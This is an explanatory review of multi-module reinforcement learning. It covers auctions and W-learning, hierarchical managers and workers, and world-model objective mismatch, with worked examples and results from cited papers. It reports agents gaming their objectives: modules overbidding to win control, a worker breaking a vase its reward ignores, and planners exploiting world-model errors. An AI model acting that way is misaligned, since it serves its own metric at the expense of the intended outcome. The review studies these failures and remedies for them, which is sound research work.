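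Pitis proves that the problem is general. The proof assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent under uncertainty and over time, so that the best plan today is still the best plan tomorrow. It also assumes that the agent is indifferent between two options whenever all its objectives are. The agent's value must then be a weighted sum of the objectives' values, with fixed weights. For two objectives with discount factors γ₁ and γ₂, the agent's own discount factor γ has to satisfy

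$$w_1\gamma_1 = w_1\gamma \qquad\text{and}\qquad w_2\gamma_2 = w_2\gamma$$

If both objectives carry some weight, this is only possible when γ₁ and γ₂ are equal.

The designer can give every module the same discount factor or let the rewards depend on the past. Pitis proposes a way to make rewards depend on the past with one extra parameter per objective. In the example, the agent could remember that one day of discounting has reduced the weight of play to 0.5 and the weight of work to 0.9. With those weights, starting work on the second day is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing for one more day is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned. However, the weight of play keeps shrinking, so the agent continues to act on its first-day preferences long afterwards.

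### When does a module gain by exaggerating?

A module that learns to predict its own return gains nothing by exaggerating. If the battery module reports 70 for staying and then collects a return of 7, training corrects the error by lowering its next report. The correction is the same whether or not the report won control of the robot.

The incentive changes if training rewards a module for what its reports bring about. Suppose the old battery module trains this way and the arbitrator adds up the reports. If the module truthfully reports 7 for staying, it loses 8 to 7 and receives a return of 2. If it reports 9, the robot stays and the module receives 7. Trial and error will therefore push its reports upwards. The delivery module can win back control by raising its own reports, and the reports soon become a poor guide to how much either module has to gain.

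Shabadi and Mallik (2026), in *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*, trained modules to bid for control of a simulated robot. When bidding carried no penalty, all the modules overbid and the system performed worse.

W-learning, the method that Humphrys introduced, lets modules compete for control without this incentive. Each module recommends an action and attaches a weight W to it, and the robot follows the module with the highest weight. Each module that loses then updates its weight:

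$$W \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,W + \alpha\,(P - A)$$

P is the return the module predicted for its own action, and A is what it got instead, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. W therefore becomes an estimate of how much the module loses when another module is in control. At the depot, with the old battery module, the delivery module loses 6 if the robot stays and the battery module loses 5 if it sets off. The delivery module would lose more, so it wins and the robot sets off.

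With two modules, W-learning picks whichever of their recommended actions has the higher total value to both. With more modules, the outcome can depend on which one starts in control. In one of Humphrys's examples, module A loses 3 when B is in control, B loses 9 when C is in control, and there are no other losses. If B starts, A takes over with a weight of 3 and stays in control, and no module loses anything. If C starts, B takes over with a weight of 9 and stays in control, even though A loses 3.

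### Auctions

An auction discourages exaggeration by making modules pay for control. In John Holland's bucket brigade (1985), the highest bidder acted and paid its bid to the previous winner. A module could therefore earn money by leaving the system in a state that other modules would pay for. On the delivery robot, a module that drives to the door might earn no points, but the module that hands over the parcel could pay it from the 10 points for delivery. In the 1990s, Eric Baum's Hayek machine also added new modules and removed those that went broke. Baum observed that a module's best bid should equal the Q-value of its action. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues wrote in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that they knew of no proof that these early schemes led to the best behaviour for the whole system.

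Their proof applies to a different pricing rule, the second-price or Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose control at a junction is worth 5 to the delivery module and 3 to the battery module. If both bid truthfully, the delivery module wins, pays 3 and gains 2. The battery module could win by bidding 6, but it would then pay 5 for something worth 3 and lose 2. The delivery module has no reason to bid less than 5, because it pays 3 with any winning bid and gains nothing if it loses. If winners paid their own bids, it would do better to bid just over 3, and its bid would no longer reveal what control was worth to it.

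The wrong module can still win control. If the battery module bids 100 and the delivery module bids 0, the battery module wins and pays nothing. The delivery module could win only by paying 100, so neither module gains by changing its bid alone, a situation economists call a Nash equilibrium.

A second problem arises when auctions follow one another. In the design by Chang and colleagues, each winner receives the highest bid in the next auction, but the next winner pays only the second-highest. A module that is already winning can therefore raise its bid without paying more. The higher bid creates what they call a market bubble, in which the previous module's work looks more valuable than it is.

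Chang and colleagues address both problems by giving every module an identical copy. Control is worth the same to both copies, so the winner always has a close competitor, and the two highest bids are equal when all modules bid truthfully. They prove that truthful bidding is then a Nash equilibrium and leads to the best policy for the whole system, although learning may not always find this equilibrium. They tested the idea in a corridor with a single reward at the far end. The versions without copies failed to find the best policy. In one of them, the module for moving left, away from the reward, outbid the module for moving right.

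The proof doesn't help with incomparable rewards, because all the money in this design comes from one global reward. If the modules have separate rewards, the scale of those rewards can still decide who wins control, even when every bid is honest. Multiplying the battery module's rewards by 100 raises the value of control at the junction from 3 to 300 for that module, so it can truthfully outbid the delivery module's 5.

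Shabadi and Mallik used auctions between modules with separate rewards. In their main test, a robot delivered food to eight cats wandering around a 30 × 30 grid, and each cat had its own module. The highest bidder controlled the robot for a fixed number of steps. In one version, only the winner lost reward in proportion to its bid, while in the other, every bidder did.

Modules can bid for control. When only the winner pays and the modules don't randomise their bids, the module with the most to gain wins at equilibrium, as long as it has enough more to gain than the others and bids can go high enough. When every module pays, the equilibrium bids are random, so the module with the most to gain can lose. For example, if control is worth 5 to that module, 3 to the next and less to the rest, it wins with probability 1 − 3/(2 × 5), or 70%.

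The version in which every module paid still performed better than the one in which only the winner paid, scoring 72.5 compared with 49.4. The score is the number of cats fed minus the number of requests that expired. A single network that gave extra weight to urgent requests scored 51.8, and other versions of the single network scored below zero. A version of W-learning with neural networks scored −10.3.

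The highest bid can also lead to the wrong choice. Suppose control is worth 5 to the module for a cat in one corner, and 3 to each of the modules for two cats in the opposite corner. The auction sends the robot to the single cat, even though the pair's combined value is higher, at 6. Shabadi and Mallik acknowledge this limitation. When they added a module for charging the robot's battery, they also raised that module's bids by an amount that depended on the battery level, so they still had to decide how much charging was worth compared with feeding cats.

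### Changing one module without disturbing the rest

One reason to build separate modules is that training can correct one without changing the others. In *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) worked out which learning algorithms make this possible. They imagine a restaurant where Colette heats the tortillas, Remy adds the meat and Alfredo wraps the burritos. If the meat makes customers ill, Remy should change the filling, but Colette and Alfredo should carry on as before.

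In technical terms, the feedback for one decision should contain no information about the feedback for another, once we know what happened and what the modules were like beforehand:

$$I(\delta_1, \dots, \delta_T \mid x, f) = 0$$

Here δₜ is the feedback for the decision at step t, x is the record of the episode, f is the set of modules before the update, and I is the amount of information the feedback signals share. There is no general way to compute this amount, so the 2021 paper instead uses the modularity criterion, which tests the algorithm's structure. An algorithm fails if its update calculates a hidden quantity that affects more than one feedback signal.

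Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, fail the test. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the calculation for each action includes a sum over all the actions. For example, suppose three actions each have a probability of one third, and the robot tries one of them and receives a reward of 1. With the usual exponential formula for turning scores into probabilities, the update raises that action's score in proportion to 2/3 and lowers each of the other two scores in proportion to 1/3, even though the robot has not tried those actions.

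Methods that add up rewards over several steps fail too, because the same sum affects several decisions. One-step methods such as Sarsa and Q-learning pass if no two steps in the episode lead to the same state. For full independence, the modules must also have separate weights. The auction system with copied modules meets both requirements.

Chang and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice with a task that required three decisions in a row. After training, they altered the task so that only the last decision had to change. The auction system adapted 13.9 times as efficiently as PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, although the two had learned the original task about equally fast. A version of PPO with a separate network for each action adapted faster than ordinary PPO but still more slowly than the auction system. This version seemed to unlearn and then relearn the first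 two decisions, which were already correct.

In another experiment, the agents learned a second task and then returned to the first. The auction system relearned the first task more than ten times as efficiently as ordinary PPO, but PPO with separate networks did just as well, so separate weights seem to have mattered more than independent feedback. The tasks were very small, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to larger systems.

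A system can also adapt by gaining or losing whole modules, even if it does not meet these requirements. Shabadi and Mallik's modules share one network and learn through PPO. After training with eight cats, the system could serve up to 14 without further training, because each new cat got another copy of the same module.

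## What goes wrong when one module sets goals for another?

In an auction, several modules compete to choose the same action. A hierarchy removes that competition by putting one module, the manager, in charge of another, the worker. The manager sets subgoals, like the delivery robot's waypoints, and the worker tries to reach them. Engineers use this layout mainly for long tasks with rare rewards. Language-model orchestrators divide work similarly.

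### Feudal learning

*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1993) describes a system modelled on a feudal estate. Each manager sets tasks for its sub-managers, decides how to reward or punish them, and answers to a manager above it.

Under reward hiding, a sub-manager receives reward for carrying out its command, even if the command was a mistake. If it fails to carry out the command but achieves its manager's goal anyway, it receives nothing. Low-level modules can therefore become good at navigating before the system has reached the final goal. Under information hiding, a manager receives information about the state only at the level of detail of its own commands, and a sub-manager has no access to the task its manager was given. This keeps each module's learning problem small.

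Dayan and Hinton tested the system on a maze of 32 × 32 squares. They divided the maze into quarters, each quarter into quarters, and so on, with a manager for every area. A manager could order a move north, south, east or west, or a search within the current area. At first the system learned more slowly than ordinary Q-learning, because the lower levels made many moves that didn't carry out their commands. Later it learned much faster, and the same thing happened after they moved the goal. They made little effort to tune either learner, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

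The hierarchy also caused some bad moves. In one square of the maze, a trained system went north when south was better, which Dayan and Hinton blamed on how they had divided the maze. They noted that a sub-manager could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager if it knew the task set two levels up, but if every module knew everything, each would have to learn the whole problem.

Later systems, such as some of those described in *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, have just two levels, one manager and one worker. Elashaal, Hfaiedh and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Soft Actor-Critic for Sparse-Reward Long-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, use a common formula for the worker's reward:

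$$r^{\text{worker}}_t = -\lVert f(s_{t+1}) - g_t \rVert$$

Here g is the subgoal, and f picks out the part of the state that the subgoal refers to, such as the robot's position. If a move leaves the worker 4 metres from the subgoal, it receives −4. Meanwhile, the manager receives the discounted task reward that the system collects over the K steps until the next subgoal:

$$R^{\text{manager}}_t = \sum_{i=0}^{K-1} \gamma^i r_{t+i}$$

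### The broken vase

The worker's formula contains nothing but the distance to the subgoal. Suppose the delivery robot has to cross an entrance hall to reach a customer's desk. The manager picks the desk as the subgoal, and to keep the arithmetic simple, the worker loses 1 point per step until it arrives. One path takes 4 steps but knocks over a vase, and a clean path takes 6. The worker takes the short path because it loses 4 points instead of 6. The global reward is 10 for the delivery, minus 1 per step and minus 5 for a broken vase:

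| Path | Worker's reward | Global reward |
|---|---|---|
| Short, breaks the vase | −4 | 10 − 4 − 5 = 1 |
| Clean | −6 | 10 − 6 = 4 |

More training would only make the worker break the vase more reliably. The failure passes the perfect-module test if it would remain even with both modules perfect at their own objectives, and this depends on which subgoals the manager can choose. If the manager can set a waypoint on the clean path, a perfect manager will do so and collect 4. If the desk is the only subgoal available, or the manager's view is too coarse to include the vase, the failure passes the test.

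*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog* (2019) describes this weakness of workers that learn only from subgoal rewards. It proposes giving both levels some of the task reward, with adjustable weights. In the entrance hall, the worker would switch to the clean path once its reward included more than 40% of the vase penalty, since 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 6. Sharing the task reward abandons reward hiding, and someone has to choose the weights.

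*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model, GPT-4o, to write separate extra rewards for the manager and the worker. A person describes the desired behaviour in plain words, and GPT-4o turns the description into several candidate reward programs. The method discards programs that don't run, trains agents with the rest and keeps those that still complete the task. The manager's extra reward can depend on the previous subtask, and the worker's on the current one. In a simulated kitchen, the manager had to alternate between apples and eggs, while the worker had to keep away from a stool whenever it was fetching or delivering an egg.

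They compared this method with agents trained on task and subgoal rewards alone, and with agents whose extra reward depended only on the current state and action. The table gives the share of agents that achieved the highest possible combined score for the task and the described behaviour:

| Simulated task | No extra reward | Single extra reward | Separate extra rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering rescue supplies | 0% | 12.5% | 69.2% |
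| Moving apples and eggs | 0% | 0% | 62.5% |
| Making a salad | 0% | 10% | 92.9% |

For the two kinds of extra reward, the percentages cover only agents that completed the task. Thirty people also watched videos of two of the tasks. In the rescue task, they rated the agents' overall obedience at 4.64 out of 5 with separate rewards and 3.46 with a single reward.

The closest measured result to the vase example comes from the agents without an extra reward, which regularly carried supplies through hazardous zones and went near the stool. But the manager's reward didn't penalise those things either, so the experiment shows agents ignoring what their rewards leave out rather than a conflict between levels. Some of the benefit of separate rewards also came from extra information. A single reward could have expressed the rule about alternating items if its inputs had included the previous subtask.

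### Subgoals the worker cannot reach

A manager can choose a sensible subgoal that its worker cannot reach. *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) points out that a worker given a wrong subgoal pursues it without taking the final goal into account.

*Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (Grislain, Kappel and colleagues, 2026) reports the mismatch in simulated robot arms. The planner receives an instruction and generates a series of images showing how the scene should look at each stage. A controller then moves the arm to make the scene match each image. Both modules first learn from demonstrations. In the main benchmark, CALVIN, people produced these by steering the arm remotely. The planner therefore learns to propose scenes that a human operator could produce, whether or not the controller can.

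This failure passes the perfect-module test because even a planner that imitated human plans perfectly would propose subgoals the controller can't achieve. The failure would not pass the test if the planner learned from the global reward, because a perfect planner would then avoid subgoals that don't help earn that reward.

The ORCHID method trains the two modules together. The system makes several attempts at each task and saves the first success. Both modules then train on the saved attempts, so the planner learns from scenes the controller actually reached, and the controller learns from attempts that followed the planner's images. The cycle repeats.

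CALVIN scores a system by how many of five consecutive tasks it completes before failing. Three rounds of ORCHID raised the average from 2.69 to 4.28, and a fourth, longer round raised it to 4.52. FLOWER, a much larger pretrained model, scored 4.35 without practising in the simulator. In a simpler block-moving environment, one round raised the success rate from 70% to over 94%.

Grislain and colleagues also retrained each module separately, with the same amount of data each time:

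| Planner learned from | Controller learned from | Tasks in a row | Error at the last subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | Human demonstrations | 2.69 | 16.7 |
| Robot's successes | Human demonstrations | 2.45 | 14.6 |
| Human demonstrations | Robot's successes | 2.86 | 15.6 |
| Robot's successes | Robot's successes | 2.89 | 12.8 |

The error is the pixel difference between the planned scene and the scene the controller reached. Retraining only the planner made its subgoals easier to reach, but the system completed fewer tasks. Grislain and colleagues think the system did worse because the controller had learned to follow human-style plans. An image also leaves out details, such as how the arm should approach an object, so the controller can match the image and still fail the task.

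Retraining the controller alone achieved most of the gain in completed tasks. The total gain of 0.20 is small compared with the improvement over three full rounds, during which the system kept collecting new data. Better coordination therefore explains only part of ORCHID's success. The retrained controller did slightly worse than the original when it followed plans taken from human demonstrations, at 87.6% against 90.0%. Modules that adapt to each other may become harder to replace separately. The method learns from early successes, so it stalls if the initial system almost never succeeds.

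### A manager that learns from a changing worker

Even a worker that can eventually reach every subgoal causes problems while it is still learning. Suppose the manager sends the delivery robot down a narrow alley, and the untrained worker hits a wall. The manager then lowers its estimate of the alley's value. A week later the worker can drive through the alley easily, but the manager's stored experience still includes the crash. Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues explain in *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that the manager can't distinguish a poor subgoal from one the worker could not yet reach. The worker also has to learn while the manager keeps changing the subgoals.

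Kreidieh and colleagues observed this instability by measuring how much the worker's behaviour shifted during training. The instability mostly fails the perfect-module test, since two modules that had finished learning would no longer disturb each other. But it can do lasting damage. If the manager stops setting goals in the alley, the worker never practises there, so the manager never has a reason to set goals there again. Neither module would gain by changing alone, so this would be a coordination failure.

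HIRO, an influential method from 2018, rewrites the manager's old experience to fit the current worker. Suppose the manager set a subgoal of moving 10 metres north, and the worker moved 6 metres north-east. HIRO generates several alternative subgoals close to the worker's actual movement. It then picks the one that makes the recorded actions most likely under the worker's current policy, and trains the manager as if it had set that subgoal.

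The rewritten record no longer contains the manager's real decision. *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* (2026) points out that the manager then learns nothing directly about the subgoal it chose, although it still has to evaluate such subgoals in future. An earlier method, Hierarchical Actor-Critic, replaces the manager's chosen subgoal with the outcome the worker achieved, as if the worker had carried out its instructions perfectly. That correction is valid only if the manager's reward doesn't depend on the worker's path. In the entrance hall, the reward does depend on the path, because both paths end at the desk but only one breaks the vase.

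### Paying the manager for the worker's success

Kreidieh and colleagues tried giving the manager a direct interest in how well the worker does. They added a share λ of the worker's expected return to the manager's:

$$\eta'_{\text{manager}} = \eta_{\text{manager}} + \lambda\,\eta_{\text{worker}}$$

In one test, a simulated four-legged robot called Ant earned a point for each apple it collected and lost a point for each bomb it touched. With a share of 0.01, the best return was 4.10, compared with 3.04 for the same hierarchy without sharing. The worker's behaviour also shifted less during training. Larger shares slowed learning or stopped it.

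Giving the manager too large a share, λ, of the worker's reward should also lead it to set trivial subgoals. Suppose a delivery is worth 10 points and the customer is 10 metres away. If the worker moves 1 metre per step and receives minus its remaining distance after each step, its rewards total −9 − 8 − … − 0 = −45. Ignoring discounting, the manager gets 10 − 45λ for the delivery. If it tells the worker to stay where it is, the worker's distance is always zero and the manager gets 0. The manager therefore gets more by keeping the worker still when λ is above about 0.22. With a share of 0.01, the worker's penalties reduce the manager's reward for the delivery by only 0.45 points.

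This failure passes the perfect-module test, because a manager that perfectly maximised the combined reward would set the trivial subgoal. However, it is still a prediction. Kreidieh and colleagues didn't report it, and their results are some evidence that it isn't why large shares stopped training. Trivial subgoals would have sharply raised the worker's reward, but with large shares that reward was not significantly higher than with the best-performing share. The researchers instead attribute the problem to an overly strong training signal from the worker.

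Srivastava and Jerath (2026), in *S3*, reward the manager for choosing subgoals with predictable results. If the worker sometimes gets stuck in a narrow doorway but always reaches a nearby junction, the junction is the safer subgoal. A separate network learns to predict the spread of places where the worker may end up after c steps. The method turns this spread into a penalty Φ, and the manager receives the change in Φ on top of the task reward:

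$$\Phi = -\beta \,\operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Cov}(s_{t+c}\mid s_t, g_t), \qquad \text{extra reward} = \Phi_{\text{now}} - \Phi_{\text{before}}$$

The trace of the covariance matrix, tr Cov, is the total variance of the worker's final state, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.1 and three subgoals in a row have variances of 4, 1 and 1. Starting from Φ = 0, the manager receives −0.4, then +0.3, then 0. The intermediate penalties cancel out, so the total is −0.1. A long series of trivial subgoals therefore earns nothing extra, whereas a direct share of the worker's reward would favour trivial subgoals at every step. In theory, this kind of reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

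Srivastava and Jerath checked for trivial subgoals in one task by plotting where the worker ended up. Its final positions clustered around the subgoals rather than its starting points, so it was still making real progress. They also compared success rates on three tasks after 5 million training steps, averaged over five runs. HRAC is an earlier method that restricts the manager to nearby subgoals.

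| Task | S3 | HIRO | HRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block into a gap and cross it | 37% | 6% | 0% |
| Push a block out of the way | 19% | 13% | 18% |
| Walk through a maze | 83% | 79% | 83% |

The advantage is clear only on the first task. One bad push in that task can make success impossible, so predictable results are especially valuable. The differences on the other two tasks are within the variation between runs.

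### Options that turn into copies

A manager can also choose from a set of learned skills instead of describing a place to reach. Each skill, called an option, is a policy with a rule for when it ends and returns control to the manager. Option-critic, a method from 2017, trains the options, their ending rules and the manager on the task reward.

*Diversity Enriched Option-Critic* (Kamat and Precup, 2020) describes how several options may learn nearly the same behaviour, or one may take over the whole task. In its tests on simulated robots, ordinary option-critic ended up relying on a single option. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) explains that options can also shrink until each lasts for only one action. The system then works like a learner without a hierarchy. Individual actions are enough to solve these tasks, so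 the task reward does nothing to make options differ.

Kamat and Precup added a reward for options that choose different actions in the same state, and encouraged options to end where they differ most. On a simple four-room map, their agent learned the first task about as fast as option-critic. When they moved the goal, it recovered faster, with a gap of almost 70 steps. It also performed better on simulated robots, though it learned more slowly at first.

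*When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) questions whether the original method needed several options at all. The method's standard settings make an option commit to the first action that looks good in a given place and then stop learning there. In one version of the four-room task, a typical option was stuck on a wrong action in about 59% of places, however many options there were. With eight options, all of them were stuck in the same place only 4% of the time, so the additional options were acting as backups.

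To test this explanation, Liu and Jing trained agents for 500 episodes and then copied them. They trained one copy as before and made the other take a random action 10% of the time. After another 500 episodes, they tested both without those random actions and calculated the expected number of steps to the goal:

| Number of options | Trained as before | Trained with random actions |
|---|---|---|
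| 1 | 307 | 55 |
| 2 | 153 | 67 |
| 4 | 79 | 69 |
| 8 | 56 | 60 |

One option with enough exploration did as well as eight options without it. In another test, adding options helped almost exactly as much when every option had to return control after a single step, so the benefit didn't come from following an option for longer.

Options do collapse into copies of one another, but this fails the perfect-module test because all the parts share the task reward. If one perfect option can solve the task, identical copies of it don't lower the score. Copies do harm when the options are unreliable, because they all get stuck in the same places, or when the task changes and the agent needs a skill that the old reward gave it no incentive to keep.

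## What happens when perception is trained for accuracy and planning for results?

In a pipeline, the earlier module only supplies information, and the planner decides what to do with it. Engineers usually train the earlier module for accuracy, while the planner looks for the actions that earn the most reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this difference in objectives "objective mismatch" in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*.

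They studied it in systems with a world model, a module that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Training raises the probability that the model p gives to the next states in its records, while the planner picks the actions with the highest predicted reward:

$$\text{model: } \max_{p} \sum_i \log p(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i) \qquad\qquad \text{planner: } \max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+T}} \mathbb{E} \sum_{i=t}^{t+T} r(s_i, a_i)$$

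The world model's training objective does not include the reward r, so the delivery robot's model may improve its score as much by predicting how leaves blow across the pavement as by predicting where a pedestrian will step.

### Why planners find a model's mistakes

Suppose the robot compares ten plans, each with a true value of 0. The world model's estimates are right on average, but each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, which is about 1.54 on average. With a hundred plans, the highest estimate is about 2.5 on average. The planner therefore usually picks a plan that the model has overrated.

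Choosing the plan that looks best does no harm when all the plans are equally good, but it does when the model is less reliable about the bad ones. Suppose a robot has ten familiar routes worth 1 each, which the model typically misjudges by 0.1, and ten untried shortcuts worth 0, which it typically misjudges by 1. On average, the best-looking familiar route will seem to be worth about 1.15 and the best-looking shortcut about 1.54. The planner will take a worthless shortcut roughly three times in four. With a hundred shortcuts, it will do so almost every time.

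If the model's records are almost all of familiar routes, it can get the best score available to it and still be wrong about the shortcuts. The failure then passes the perfect-module test.

Accuracy does offer some protection, but the known guarantee is weak. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, quote a bound on the gap between the return J that a policy would earn inside the model and the return it earns in reality. If the policy behaves exactly like the one that collected the data, the bound is

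$$|J_{\text{model}} - J_{\text{real}}| \le \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

Here R_max is the largest possible reward, and ε limits the model's average error on the data. The error is a KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards between 0 and 1 and an ε of just 0.01, the bound is 12.7. No policy can earn a return above 10 under these conditions, so the bound guarantees nothing. A planner is supposed to find new behaviour, and a policy that behaves differently from the one in the data adds another term to the bound.

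### The experiments of 2020

Lambert and colleagues measured how closely a world model's accuracy correlates with the reward a planner earns when using it. They tested this in two simulated tasks: cartpole, in which a cart moves back and forth to keep a pole upright, and half-cheetah, in which a two-legged body learns to run. They trained 1,000 world models for cartpole and 2,400 for half-cheetah, then ran the same kind of planner with each one.

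In one study, models that were more accurate on data from expert performances tended to earn more reward. There was no clear trend between reward and accuracy on data that covered the whole range of states. A cartpole model can be excellent at predicting the motion of a pole that has already fallen over, but this doesn't help a planner that keeps the pole upright.

An automatic search edited one cartpole model to make it worse for planning without making it less accurate. It changed only the last layer, about 1% of the model's weights, to lower the reward, with a heavy penalty for any loss of accuracy. The reward fell from 176 to 98, and the accuracy score rose slightly. Because the search was designed to find a bad model, the result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one. It does prove that the accuracy score can't be used to identify which of the two models is worse for planning.

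As a remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave each training example a weight that shrank with its distance from the best path through the task. This helped when there was little data, but made results more variable when there was a lot. Training only on examples very close to the best path also hurt performance, because the model then had too few examples of what happens after a small mistake. The method also requires knowing the best path in advance.

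### Giving both modules the same objective

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, trained the world model and the policy to raise a single score. It is the discounted sum of an adjusted reward, which the policy collects inside the model:

$$\tilde r = (1-\gamma)\log r + \log\frac{p(s'\mid s,a)}{q(s'\mid s,a)} + \text{constant}$$

In this formula, p is the real probability of the next state and q is the model's probability. If the model overestimates the probability of an event, the second term is negative, and the policy loses reward for relying on that event.

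The resulting world model is optimistic by design. Leaving discounting aside, suppose a delivery has two equally likely outcomes, worth 9 and 1, so its real average is 5. The model that maximises the joint score weights each outcome's probability by its return, so it gives the better outcome a probability of 90% and the worse one 10%. Under those probabilities, the delivery's average value is 8.2. But the adjustment, which adds the log of the real probability divided by the model's probability, cancels the optimism, since log 9 + log(0.5/0.9) and log 1 + log(0.5/0.1) both equal log 5.

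Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, for any world model and any policy, the joint score is never higher than the logarithm of the real expected return. A policy with a high score must therefore do at least that well in reality, and it cannot gain by exploiting the model's mistakes. The guarantee can be loose in tasks with many steps, where the score may be well below the real value.

The proof also needs the real probabilities, which nobody knows, so the method estimates the ratio with a classifier, a third network that learns to distinguish real events from the model's predictions. The guarantee holds only if the classifier is optimal. Otherwise the policy may learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes instead. The practical algorithm departs from the theory in other ways too. It performed about as well as earlier methods, and better on some tasks that require difficult exploration.

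Wei and colleagues reviewed 46 papers with solutions to objective mismatch and sorted them into four families. Control-as-inference derives the objectives of the model and the policy from one problem in probability, as Eysenbach and colleagues do. Distribution correction adjusts for training data that don't match reality or the current policy. For example, if an imagined delivery is half as likely in reality as in the model, its reward counts for half. Value-equivalence, the most common approach, only requires the model's predictions to lead to the right values, so the model could ignore the leaves. Differentiable planning, a form of end-to-end training, builds the planning procedure into the network so that the error on the final result can also correct the world model.

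### Do current world models still have the problem?

Many recent world models compress camera images into a description called a latent state, and predict the next latent state instead of the next image. Researchers still commonly choose between versions of a model by how well each predicts one step ahead.

Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, trained one such model, LeWorldModel, for five more rounds and tested its planning after each. In PushT, where the system pushes a block to a target position, accuracy kept improving but planning stopped improving after the first round:

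| Extra training rounds | Cut in prediction error | Planning success | Success in rarely seen positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 32.0% | 94.4% | 89.2% |
| 3 | 37.9% | 94.2% | 86.7% |
| 5 | 39.7% | 94.7% | 87.5% |

Across the 15 versions saved after the first round or later, the correlation between prediction error and success was −0.01. The last column shows that there was still room for improvement when the block started in a position that was rare in the training data, so the task had probably not become too easy. In TwoRoom, where an agent moves through a doorway, the extra training cut prediction error by 93%, while success fell by 0.7 percentage points. Each evaluation used only 50 test cases, so Cheung and He could have missed gains of a few points.

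In two smaller comparisons, accuracy was a misleading guide to planning performance. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), an independent reproduction of LeWorldModel, found that the version with the lowest one-step error was the worst planner of the three. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) compared four versions and found that the more accurate ones did worse at reaching distant goals. It traced the problem to the planner's measure of distance between latent states. When the agent was far from the goal, moving further away could make it look closer. A new distance measure improved planning without retraining the world model, so some apparent failures of prediction are faults in how the planner scores predictions.

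Accuracy can also be a poor guide because it includes errors that don't affect the decision. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, showed this in a small grid world where an agent fetches a key, opens a door and walks to a goal. Six numbers describe things that matter, such as the position of the key, and six describe distractions, such as an object that moves at random. They added noise to a perfect model, sometimes to the relevant numbers and sometimes to the distractions. Two models had total errors within 1% of each other, but the agent succeeded in 97% of attempts with one and 37% with the other. Across 55 models, total error had a rank correlation of −0.25 with success, compared with −0.84 for error on the relevant numbers alone.

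The experiment's design prevented distractions from affecting the planner, which guarantees part of this result. The lesson is harder to apply to a real robot, because nobody gives it a list of what matters. Wang and colleagues tried to estimate the list from a learned model, but this did not work well. The list also depends on the task. When they changed the task so that a previously irrelevant colour determined which goal was safe, the ranking of the models reversed.

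Even errors about relevant things may be harmless if they affect every plan equally. Suppose two routes take 10 and 11 minutes. A model that predicts 15 and 16 is off by 5 minutes on each but still picks the faster route, while one that predicts 11 and 10 is off by only 1 minute on each but picks the slower route.

In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the prediction error shared by all candidate plans from the error in the predicted differences between plans. They tested four families of world models on four tasks, and the shared error was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations. In six of those 14, however, correcting only the differences led to better choices than correcting only the shared error, even though it left more total error. These corrections used the true outcomes, which a working planner doesn't have. In a separate test on LeWorldModel,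 correcting the shared error worked better on two tasks, so there is no general rule about which part to fix. The researchers then did 72 training runs using various objectives, several of them aimed at the differences between plans. Some objectives improved the predictions, but the researchers could not confirm that any led to more completed tasks than ordinary training of the same length.

### When longer planning makes the plan worse

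The arithmetic of the ten plans suggests that a longer search should find more of the model's mistakes. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested this on published world models. Their main planner samples 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 that the model predicts will end closest to the goal, samples 300 more like those, and repeats this 30 times. After every round, the researchers ran the current plan in a simulator to see whether it worked.

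In Wall, where an agent has to get through a door into another room, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60. Meanwhile, the model predicted that the plans kept getting better. The planner ended with a failing plan on 52% of the problems it had solved in at least one round.

The problem is common but not universal. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems the planner had solved at some point. In the other six, the figure was at most 8%.

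Limiting actions to the range in the training data raised success on the Wall task from 39% to 52% but lowered it on two others. The model's own predictions were also little help in spotting bad plans, because the planner had already selected plans with good predicted outcomes.

Tian and colleagues instead trained a small network to infer the actions from the predicted states. If a plan contains a movement of 9 metres but the predicted states are only 2 metres apart, the planner lowers the plan's score. The models predict one state for every five actions, so the states show only the total movement over those five actions, and the network compares totals. This check raised success on Wall to 76% and added at most 3.1% to the planning time.

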